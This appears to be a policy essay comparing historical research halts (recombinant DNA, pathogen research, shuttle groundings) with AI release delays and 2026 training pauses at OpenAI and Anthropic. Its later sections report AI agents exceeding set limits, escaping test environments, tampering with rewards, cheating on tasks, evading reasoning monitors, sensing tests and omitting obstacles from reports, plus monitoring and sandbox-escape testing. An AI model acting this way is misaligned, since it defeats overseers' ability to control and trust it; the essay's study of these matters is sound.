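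NIH scientists also tested the fear directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and feeding the living bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. According to the University of Utah, most experiments with the K-12 strain of *E. coli* no longer need approval from a biosafety committee.

So χ1776 protected people from a danger that was already very small. The evidence that the danger was small was more valuable, because it let biologists drop precautions they didn't need. The moratorium had forbidden experiments like the polyoma one, so while everyone complied, nobody could do the test that would help settle how large the danger was. The NIH scientists eventually did it in a high-security laboratory under the guidelines.

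People still disagree about whether the halt was worthwhile. Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it as an overreaction to an imaginary danger. Defenders answer that nobody could have known this in 1974, and that voluntary restraint helped prevent much stricter laws. Critics from the other side complain that the scientists at Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The guidelines had lasted nearly 50 years when NIH proposed, in its *Request for Comment* (2026), to replace them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes red tape for low-risk research.

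### The bird flu pause

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments could consider the risks.

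The researchers paused their work for a year. During that time, the US government issued a policy for reviewing research that others could misuse, health officials in several countries reconsidered how laboratories should handle the new viruses, and *Nature* and *Science* published the two disputed papers. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, except where governments had yet to decide on the rules. The US government published its rules the following month.

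Almost all of this was administrative work. The pause is also hard to credit for it, because public alarm over the ferret experiments would have forced governments to act anyway. The researchers gave other people time but could not decide how those people used it.

### The funding pause of 2014

The United States began its own halt in October 2014, when the government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Two accidents earlier that year had made officials doubt laboratories' safety claims, although neither involved an enhanced virus. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mistakenly sent live anthrax to another laboratory, and in July somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government cold room.

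The NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The NIH later let about half of them continue.

The government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the risks and benefits, and the firm produced a report of about 1,000 pages in 2016. Gryphon could estimate whether one virus was more dangerous to work with than another, but it could not reliably estimate how often either would escape, because nobody had good data on how often people in high-security laboratories make mistakes. Collecting those data would have been obvious safety work for a three-year halt, but nobody was assigned to do it.

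The same year, a federal advisory board concluded that a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework in December 2017, and the funding pause ended. Under the framework, a panel would review proposals expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic before HHS agencies funded them.

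HHS lists only four projects that this panel reviewed. Two were bird flu projects that the pause had interrupted. The panel asked for changes that would lower the risks and raise the benefits, and the money began to flow again in 2019, more than four years after the halt began. Reviewers objected to the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two, which agencies referred in 2019 and 2024, and the NIH did not fund those parts. (GAO tells the story of the 2019 project differently. In its account the panel found the work acceptable with extra safeguards, and the NIH funded it after the researchers had switched to other methods.)

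Four reviews in about seven years could mean that very few people propose such experiments, or that agencies refer too few of them. GAO suspected that the framework allowed agencies to refer too few. Funding agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen, but they had no standard for interpreting this phrase. The panel's advice wasn't binding, and the framework did not cover privately funded work. In a later report, GAO found that HHS's procedures generally do assess an experiment's dangers and proposed safeguards, though the department does not always share its findings with the public.

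The pause probably led to the framework sooner, and the framework may have prevented a few dangerous experiments, which is a real but small gain for a three-year pause.

### The second funding halt

The government replaced the framework with a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that research institutions had already prepared to follow it.

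The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. In June, the NIH cut off such work in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the NIH had suspended dozens of grants, some for research long considered essential to public health.

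The 120-day deadline passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for missing it. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

Under this policy, the United States Government (2026) will not fund work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, such as helping it spread or evade a vaccine, if serious harm to society could result. A single independent board will review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declare that the rules don't apply. The government only encourages laboratories that take no federal money to follow similar procedures. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’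 gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the planned start.

ASM (2026) says the policy's categories are so broad that it will make responding to outbreaks harder. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against these experiments for years, praises the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. In *Headwinds and harm*, he challenges defenders to name one case where dangerous gain-of-function work helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. GAO says gain-of-function research led to influenza vaccines, but it uses the term for a much wider range of experiments than he does.

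It is too early to tell whether the new board will make research safer. But the second halt set aside safety rules that institutions were ready to apply the next day, and their replacement took over a year to write.

### The shuttle after Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. NASA grounded the remaining shuttles for 32 months. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint between two segments of a booster rocket. Rubber rings should have sealed the joint, but they had stiffened in the cold, and hot gas burned through.

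NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, redesigned the joint, adding a third ring, electric heaters and a metal lip to stop the joint from opening. They fired full-size boosters on the ground, including one whose seals they had deliberately damaged, and an outside panel of engineers reviewed the work. NASA also improved the brakes, gave crews a way to bail out during gliding flight and set up a new safety office. Shuttles flew 110 more times, and no booster joint caused another accident.

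The redesign clearly passes the first and third tests. The second is less obvious, because engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights and Thiokol had ordered steel for an improved joint in 1985, so some version of the fix would have come without a grounding. But NASA had planned to keep launching with the old joint until the new one was ready, which is why *Challenger* flew with it, and the halt delayed the next launch until the joint was fixed.

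The new safety office was less successful than the redesigned joint, which had worked for more than 14 years by the time *Columbia* broke up over Texas in 2003. The investigators found many of the organisational failures that Rogers had described. Managers had again come to accept a fault because it had recurred without disaster, and they were again under pressure to keep to a launch schedule.

### The shuttle after Columbia

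A piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February 2003, hot gas got in through the hole, and all seven astronauts died. NASA grounded the shuttle fleet for almost 30 months.

The investigators made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before flying again. NASA removed the ramp of foam that had broken off, installed more cameras and built a long boom that astronauts could use to inspect the shuttle in orbit. It also planned for the crew of a damaged shuttle to shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. In 2005, an independent group judged that NASA had satisfied 12 of the 15 recommendations. The three it had not fully satisfied were among the hardest: stopping the tank from shedding debris, making the shuttle tougher and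 developing a way to repair it in orbit.

NASA launched *Discovery* anyway, on 26 July 2005. About two minutes into the flight, a piece of foam weighing nearly half a kilogram came off a ramp on another part of the tank, but missed the shuttle. Engineers had considered removing this ramp too, but had kept it because it had a good record and they worried about how the tank would behave without it.

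NASA grounded the fleet again for almost a year. Engineers found cracks in the foam of another tank after filling it with supercold fuel and draining it in tests, which suggested that filling a tank damaged its foam. They removed the second ramp. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed the next launch because other pieces of foam still worried them. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because a crew could now take refuge on the space station. The launch went well, and the shuttles flew until 2011 without losing another crew.

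After thirty months and a great deal of money, engineers had therefore not solved the problem that caused the accident. They could test foam samples on the ground but could not reproduce everything that happens to a full tank during launch, so they learned the rest by flying. The precautions that didn't depend on understanding the foam worked better. On the 2005 flight, an inspection found strips of material sticking out between *Discovery*'s heat-shield tiles, and an astronaut pulled them out by hand.

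### What the productive halts had in common

Four conditions might explain why some halts produced more safety work than others. The ratings in the table are judgments, and someone else might reasonably rate a few of them differently.

| Halt | Defined problem | Owner with a budget | Test for resuming | Access to the thing studied | Main safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Yes, mainly the NIH | Yes, a limit on survival | Partial | A weakened strain, then evidence of low risk |
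| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Partial | No | No | Little | New review rules |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Partial | Only for a study | Only a new policy | Little | A review panel |
| Shuttle, 1986–88 | Yes | Yes, NASA | Yes, including full-size firings | Yes | A joint that did not fail again |
| Shuttle, 2003–05 | Yes | Yes, NASA | Yes, but NASA waived part of it | Partial | Inspection and rescue, but foam still came off |

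Five halts are too few to separate four conditions that tend to occur together, but the two shuttle groundings can be compared fairly closely. Both times, NASA grounded the shuttle for a similar period, knew what the fault was and had plenty of money. It could test a whole booster on the ground but not a whole tank under launch conditions, and only the booster fix worked properly the first time. This supports Belrose's view that people need to work with the real thing, at least for faults that appear only in use.

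A test for resuming matters mostly because it gives the people who most want a halt to end a reason to do the safety work. Biologists needed Curtiss's strain to do the restricted experiments, and NASA needed a working joint to fly its shuttles again. Both could end their halts by finishing the safety work. A virologist who lost funding in 2014 could not restart the project through safety research, however good, because the decision depended on a committee writing a policy.

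Funding achieved little when the task was poorly chosen. The government paid for the Gryphon study, a risk assessment which found that data on human error were missing but could not supply them. Collecting the data would have required paying laboratories to record their mistakes for several years.

The pathogen pauses arguably never had a technical problem to solve, because the main dispute was whether anyone should make such viruses at all, which engineering can't settle. A halt called over a disagreement about values will probably produce rules at best, and it would be unfair to fault it for producing no technical advances. But advocates who promise technical progress from a pause should not count on this kind of halt for it.

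### The halts nobody remembers

These cases are famous, which biases the sample. Asilomar became a model of responsible science partly because its participants kept telling the story. The shuttle groundings followed televised disasters, after which Congress was very unlikely to let NASA carry on as before. People write few memoirs and no commission reports about halts in which nothing happened, so the true share of such halts is probably higher than two in five.

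The accidents also make it hard to isolate the halt's effect. Seven deaths would have brought money and attention to the booster joint even if the other shuttles had kept flying. A better study might start with every order an aviation regulator has issued to ground a type of aircraft, then check what the manufacturer changed, whether the fault returned and how long similar repairs took when the aircraft could stay in service.

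### Where AI differs

An AI pause would resemble both shuttle groundings. Faults in existing models would be like the booster joint, which engineers could test and repair on the ground. Faults that appear only in stronger models would be more like the foam. For those, researchers may make better use of the time by developing precautions that work whatever the fault is, such as close monitoring and the ability to shut a model down, than by trying to predict each fault.

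A test for resuming AI development would be harder to write. The NIH could set a limit of one survivor in 100 million because bacteria can be grown and counted, but a capable model might behave better when it is being tested. Nobody has an equally simple number for how safe a model is, so the decision to resume could fall to a committee, as it did with the pathogen research.

AI developers also face stronger competition. In 1974, a few hundred scientists who mostly depended on public money could agree to wait, and NASA had no rival that could start flying its shuttles. Halts are much harder to achieve when private money is involved. None of the funding pauses for pathogen research stopped a laboratory that funded its own work. The leading AI companies pay for most of their research themselves, so withholding government grants would not slow them down.

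Finally, in most of these halts, people could return to the work they wanted to do only by doing the safety work. An AI company can instead spend a pause improving its products or preparing its next training run, much as weapons designers kept working through the nuclear test moratorium. If the pause ends on a fixed date, the company can resume training whether or not its safety researchers have found anything.

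## Did past delays in AI produce safety work?

For years, AI companies delayed releasing finished models but did not delay training. A company that delays only a release can test and repair the model while it trains the next one. The delays before 2026 are therefore useful evidence of what companies do with extra testing time, but they could not build up an overhang. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed some training for days or weeks at a time.

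### Finished models that waited

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only its smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one in November. OpenAI's announcement of the full release describes what it and its partners did during the delay. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate how credible the model's writing was, and the full version scored only slightly higher than the next largest, 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95 per cent of the time.

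Some of this work reached the public before the full model did, but it didn't protect anyone for long. Two master's students at Brown University had already published a replica of the model in August. A detector built for one model is also of limited use on text from the next, and in 2023 OpenAI withdrew a newer detector of AI-written text because it was wrong too often.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it chose to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Between training Claude and releasing it, Anthropic published a collection of almost 39,000 attempts to make its models misbehave, and a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according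 to written principles.

Other developers could build on both, but Anthropic could have done this research while selling the model. The delay may have helped mainly because a small company had too few people to run a product and a research programme at once. Anthropic also wanted to avoid speeding up the race between developers, but that reason applied much less after ChatGPT came out.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes tests by more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI used their findings to train the model further. The released version complied with requests for forbidden content 82 per cent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computers.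 It concluded that the model probably could not, though it had not tested the final version.

Among the early delays, this one has the best evidence of safety work, because the system card shows GPT-4's answers before and after that work. In the examples, which OpenAI chose, the early version often gave harmful help that the released version refused. The delay did not cover every use of the model. Microsoft had put an early version into its search engine, Bing, a month before the release, where it insulted and threatened some users. OpenAI had asked forecasters how to release GPT-4 without speeding up the AI race. One option they identified was to wait another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

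### A request and a pledge

A week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful models. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, wanted companies and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit, but no leading company paused.

Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the next six months anyway. In July, seven companies agreed with the White House to have outsiders test their models before release. Britain set up a government team to study frontier AI, and in September Anthropic published a policy that tied further development to safety measures. These steps fell short of the audited rules the signatories wanted, but they happened without a pause, so a six-month pause would have deserved credit only for whatever it added to them.

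Also in July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the pledged compute would soon have been a small share of its total. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was little more than 1 per cent of what it had two years later, based on Epoch AI's figures.

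People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said the team never came close to getting its 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

The benefit of a delay could depend on a promise like OpenAI's pledge of compute, although that pledge was not itself a delay. In Gan's model, a year-long pause lowers the risk much more if the compute it frees goes to safety research than if all compute goes to serving customers. OpenAI's record suggests that a voluntary promise of compute can't be relied on to produce the larger reduction in risk.

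### Shorter tests

Testing before release got shorter as models became more capable. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

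OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may well be true of existing tests, but automation helps less with faults nobody has thought to look for. In any case, GPT-4's long wait did not become a standard for later models.

### The halts of 2026

Several of the halts in 2026 followed a series of incidents that year in which AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set. Most of the evidence about the halts up to August comes from the companies, chiefly Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

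| Halt | Stated condition for resuming | Outside check of the work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for about a month, April | Repair and fresh certification of each faulty task | None reported | Some faulty tasks still got through |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, from April | Exit criteria for each team | None reported | Most teams met them by early summer |
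| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, August | Stricter isolation and monitoring | None reported | Smaller-scale training resumed first |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned run, until 28 August | More evidence of alignment | None reported | The run restarted |
| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and some training tasks, August | New monitoring and stronger isolation | METR review planned | Evaluations and most training resumed by 31 August |
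| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards | None reported for these repairs | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | None stated | None reported | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November to at least January | Satisfactory progress on safety | Outside evaluators at work in the company | The delay continued in early December |

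### Anthropic's repairs in the spring

Developers teach models many skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic scorer rewards success. Some tasks have faults that let the model earn the reward by cheating. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed signs of this in Mythos Preview and discarded three days of the model's training. By spring the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for cheating, breakage or faulty set-up, and put each one back only after fixing it.

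To see what would happen without such repairs, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model would break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before that training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This experiment is the nearest thing to a comparison group for any AI delay. But the experimental model's training was concentrated on faulty tasks, while Anthropic's normal mix contained mostly good ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that faulty tasks are dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how much danger the April freeze prevented.

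The freeze probably brought the repairs forward, since the checking system had already fallen behind. Some faulty tasks still stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour.

Anthropic began moving the roughly 150 engineers in early April, before the July disclosures, as part of a security effort separate from the summer's pauses, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions them together. Some researchers also left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with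 standing access to sensitive systems and made computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.

Anthropic says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The July incidents happened in evaluations of that kind. The reassigned staff may have prevented other attacks, but nobody can count them. Still, the episode shows that people can do real safety work during a delay and miss the next failure.

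### August at OpenAI

After the first incident in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. On 7 August it announced that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

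On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and product work continued. During the pause, engineers isolated risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which stronger models had tools. A chain of automated monitors examined these models' actions, and staff had to pause the activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

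A company under pressure to release models has good reason to put off such an expense, so the pause may have sped up this work considerably. It also gave engineers a clear incentive to do it, because many jobs could not resume until they met the new requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first. That matters because safety researchers run the same risky experiments as everyone else, so a blanket halt would have stopped them too.

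On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead with the largest run. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In announcing the restart, OpenAI cited new safety and security requirements but did not describe the evidence from smaller runs.

*Path to Astra* does include tests of Astra itself. In tests of resistance to manipulation, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by going outside them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. These differences are large, but OpenAI credits them to several long-running lines of alignment research, so some of the improvement would presumably have happened without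 a pause. Nobody trained a second Astra without the extra weeks, so it is unknown how much the extra time contributed.

### August at Anthropic

According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a temporary pause over worries about rogue agents. The company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped running its own. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect, and it isolated its riskiest tests more tightly. It also asked outside evaluators to take precautions, such as stating in every prompt what the model may not touch.

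Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks while it built a similar monitor for them. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some tasks remained paused pending human review or a better version of the monitor.

The part of this pause that put outside evaluations on hold also delayed safety work, because evaluators learned less during that time about how dangerous the new models were. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA had the same drawback. Anthropic kept the interruption short by resuming the tests as soon as the new precautions were in place.

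### A second pause and a withheld model

OpenAI paused training again in September, for 11 days. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, the company promised to resume only once it was confident that further safeguards were in place, and it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, some in software that many other organisations use. OpenAI repaired its systems, informed the software's maintainers and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that no agent had an easy way out that its monitors would miss.

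These repairs are among the most concrete results of any AI pause, and they also helped other users of the software. They show that the August work had left serious gaps. NASA likewise had to ground the shuttle a second time in 2005.

An outside review of some of OpenAI's systems does not settle whether the repairs worked. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published findings from a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the review found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

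In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes passages from the new model's safety report that show mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one of those that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that the model had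 become easier to talk out of its restrictions, and adjusted when it refuses requests.

The comparison in these passages is with GPT-6, so OpenAI may still have improved on GPT-6.1. Withholding a model also prevents whatever harm it would have done. But the available results don't suggest that two months of extra work made the next release safer than the previous one.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

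On 30 November Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei had argued in September that companies must make wise use of any time they gain, and this was his first chance to show how to do that with a pretraining delay.

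UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and related teams, and more than 100 others were moving. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal weaknesses, but it is hard to judge how much this improved safety without knowing how serious they were. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost progress, though by no means all.

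Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule for each new model that advances the frontier. For 14 days after training, the company may use the model for safety research but not for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is a small version of the pause Bostrom recommends, though he expects the most productive period to last far longer than two weeks.

Amodei calls the six-week pause very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less than six weeks relative to OpenAI. Another commenter asks how outsiders could distinguish the pause from an ordinary gap between training runs.

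techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* develops this second objection. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The company had already mentioned the delay in its October share prospectus, as a risk to investors. The blog's author therefore believes that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. But new versions of its Fable and Mythos models still came out on 9 November.

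Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, could in principle check the dates and the work. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they have begun. thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not granted the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

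### Did capabilities jump afterwards?

There was no obvious jump by early December, but one would have been very hard to see. At the growth rates Epoch AI has measured, the world's AI compute increases by about 5 per cent in two weeks and 15 per cent in six. Epoch's Capabilities Index rises by roughly half a point in two weeks. Even if OpenAI made up all the progress it lost in August at once, the effect would be too small to distinguish from an ordinary difference between two models.

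The main release after the OpenAI pauses was GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost. This was a solid improvement for two and a half months, but we can't tell from one benchmark with no established trend whether progress had sped up. OpenAI had also kept working on products throughout the August pause, so any chips or methods that accumulated may have contributed little to the new model.

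METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI, not to a recovery from the summer's pauses. At double speed, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before, but safety researchers still gain only six weeks' worth of work unless AI has sped up their work too.

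Anthropic's delay may eventually provide a slightly better test than OpenAI's pauses, because it postpones a whole stage of training. Outsiders would need to know how large a run the company had planned for November and how large a run it started. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a bigger run in January reflected extra chips, better methods or a plan that never changed.

### How much these cases can prove

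The AI delays pass the first of the three tests more easily than many halts in other fields do. Companies usually did some safety work, and in 2026 they did a lot in a few weeks. They had a defined problem, plenty of money and engineers who could work directly on the systems at fault. Many of those engineers could not resume their usual work until they had finished the repairs.

It is less clear whether the delays made the work happen sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic had just suffered embarrassing incidents when they paused in August, and would have improved their monitoring anyway, though probably more slowly and with the risky jobs still running. The April freeze is stronger evidence because Anthropic began it before the incidents became public, and its checks were falling further behind as the tasks kept changing.

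The hardest question is whether later AI became less dangerous, and almost all the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. These companies design the tests, choose which results to publish and decide when to resume. Even honest results are harder to trust when a model can detect that it is being tested. One remedy would be for a company to give its evaluators the planned dates and the conditions for resuming before a pause begins. The evaluators could then test the same model with and without the new safeguards, and publish the results whether or not they were favourable.

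These pauses were also much shorter than the proposed delays of a year or more. In Gan's model, six weeks of research at the usual share of compute would remove about 11 per cent of the later hazard if the takeoff period had already begun. That reduction would be worthwhile, but no current safety test could detect it.

The work done in a longer pause would also have to be different, because engineers can isolate a computer system or repair a faulty task in weeks and have now done much of the obvious work of this kind. Making models that reliably don't try to escape is a research problem, which Anthropic calls "unsettled science". The short pauses offer little evidence of how much progress a year would bring on that problem. They also don't show whether a company would keep its engineers on safety work for a year, after the incidents had left the news and its competitors had begun to catch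 up.
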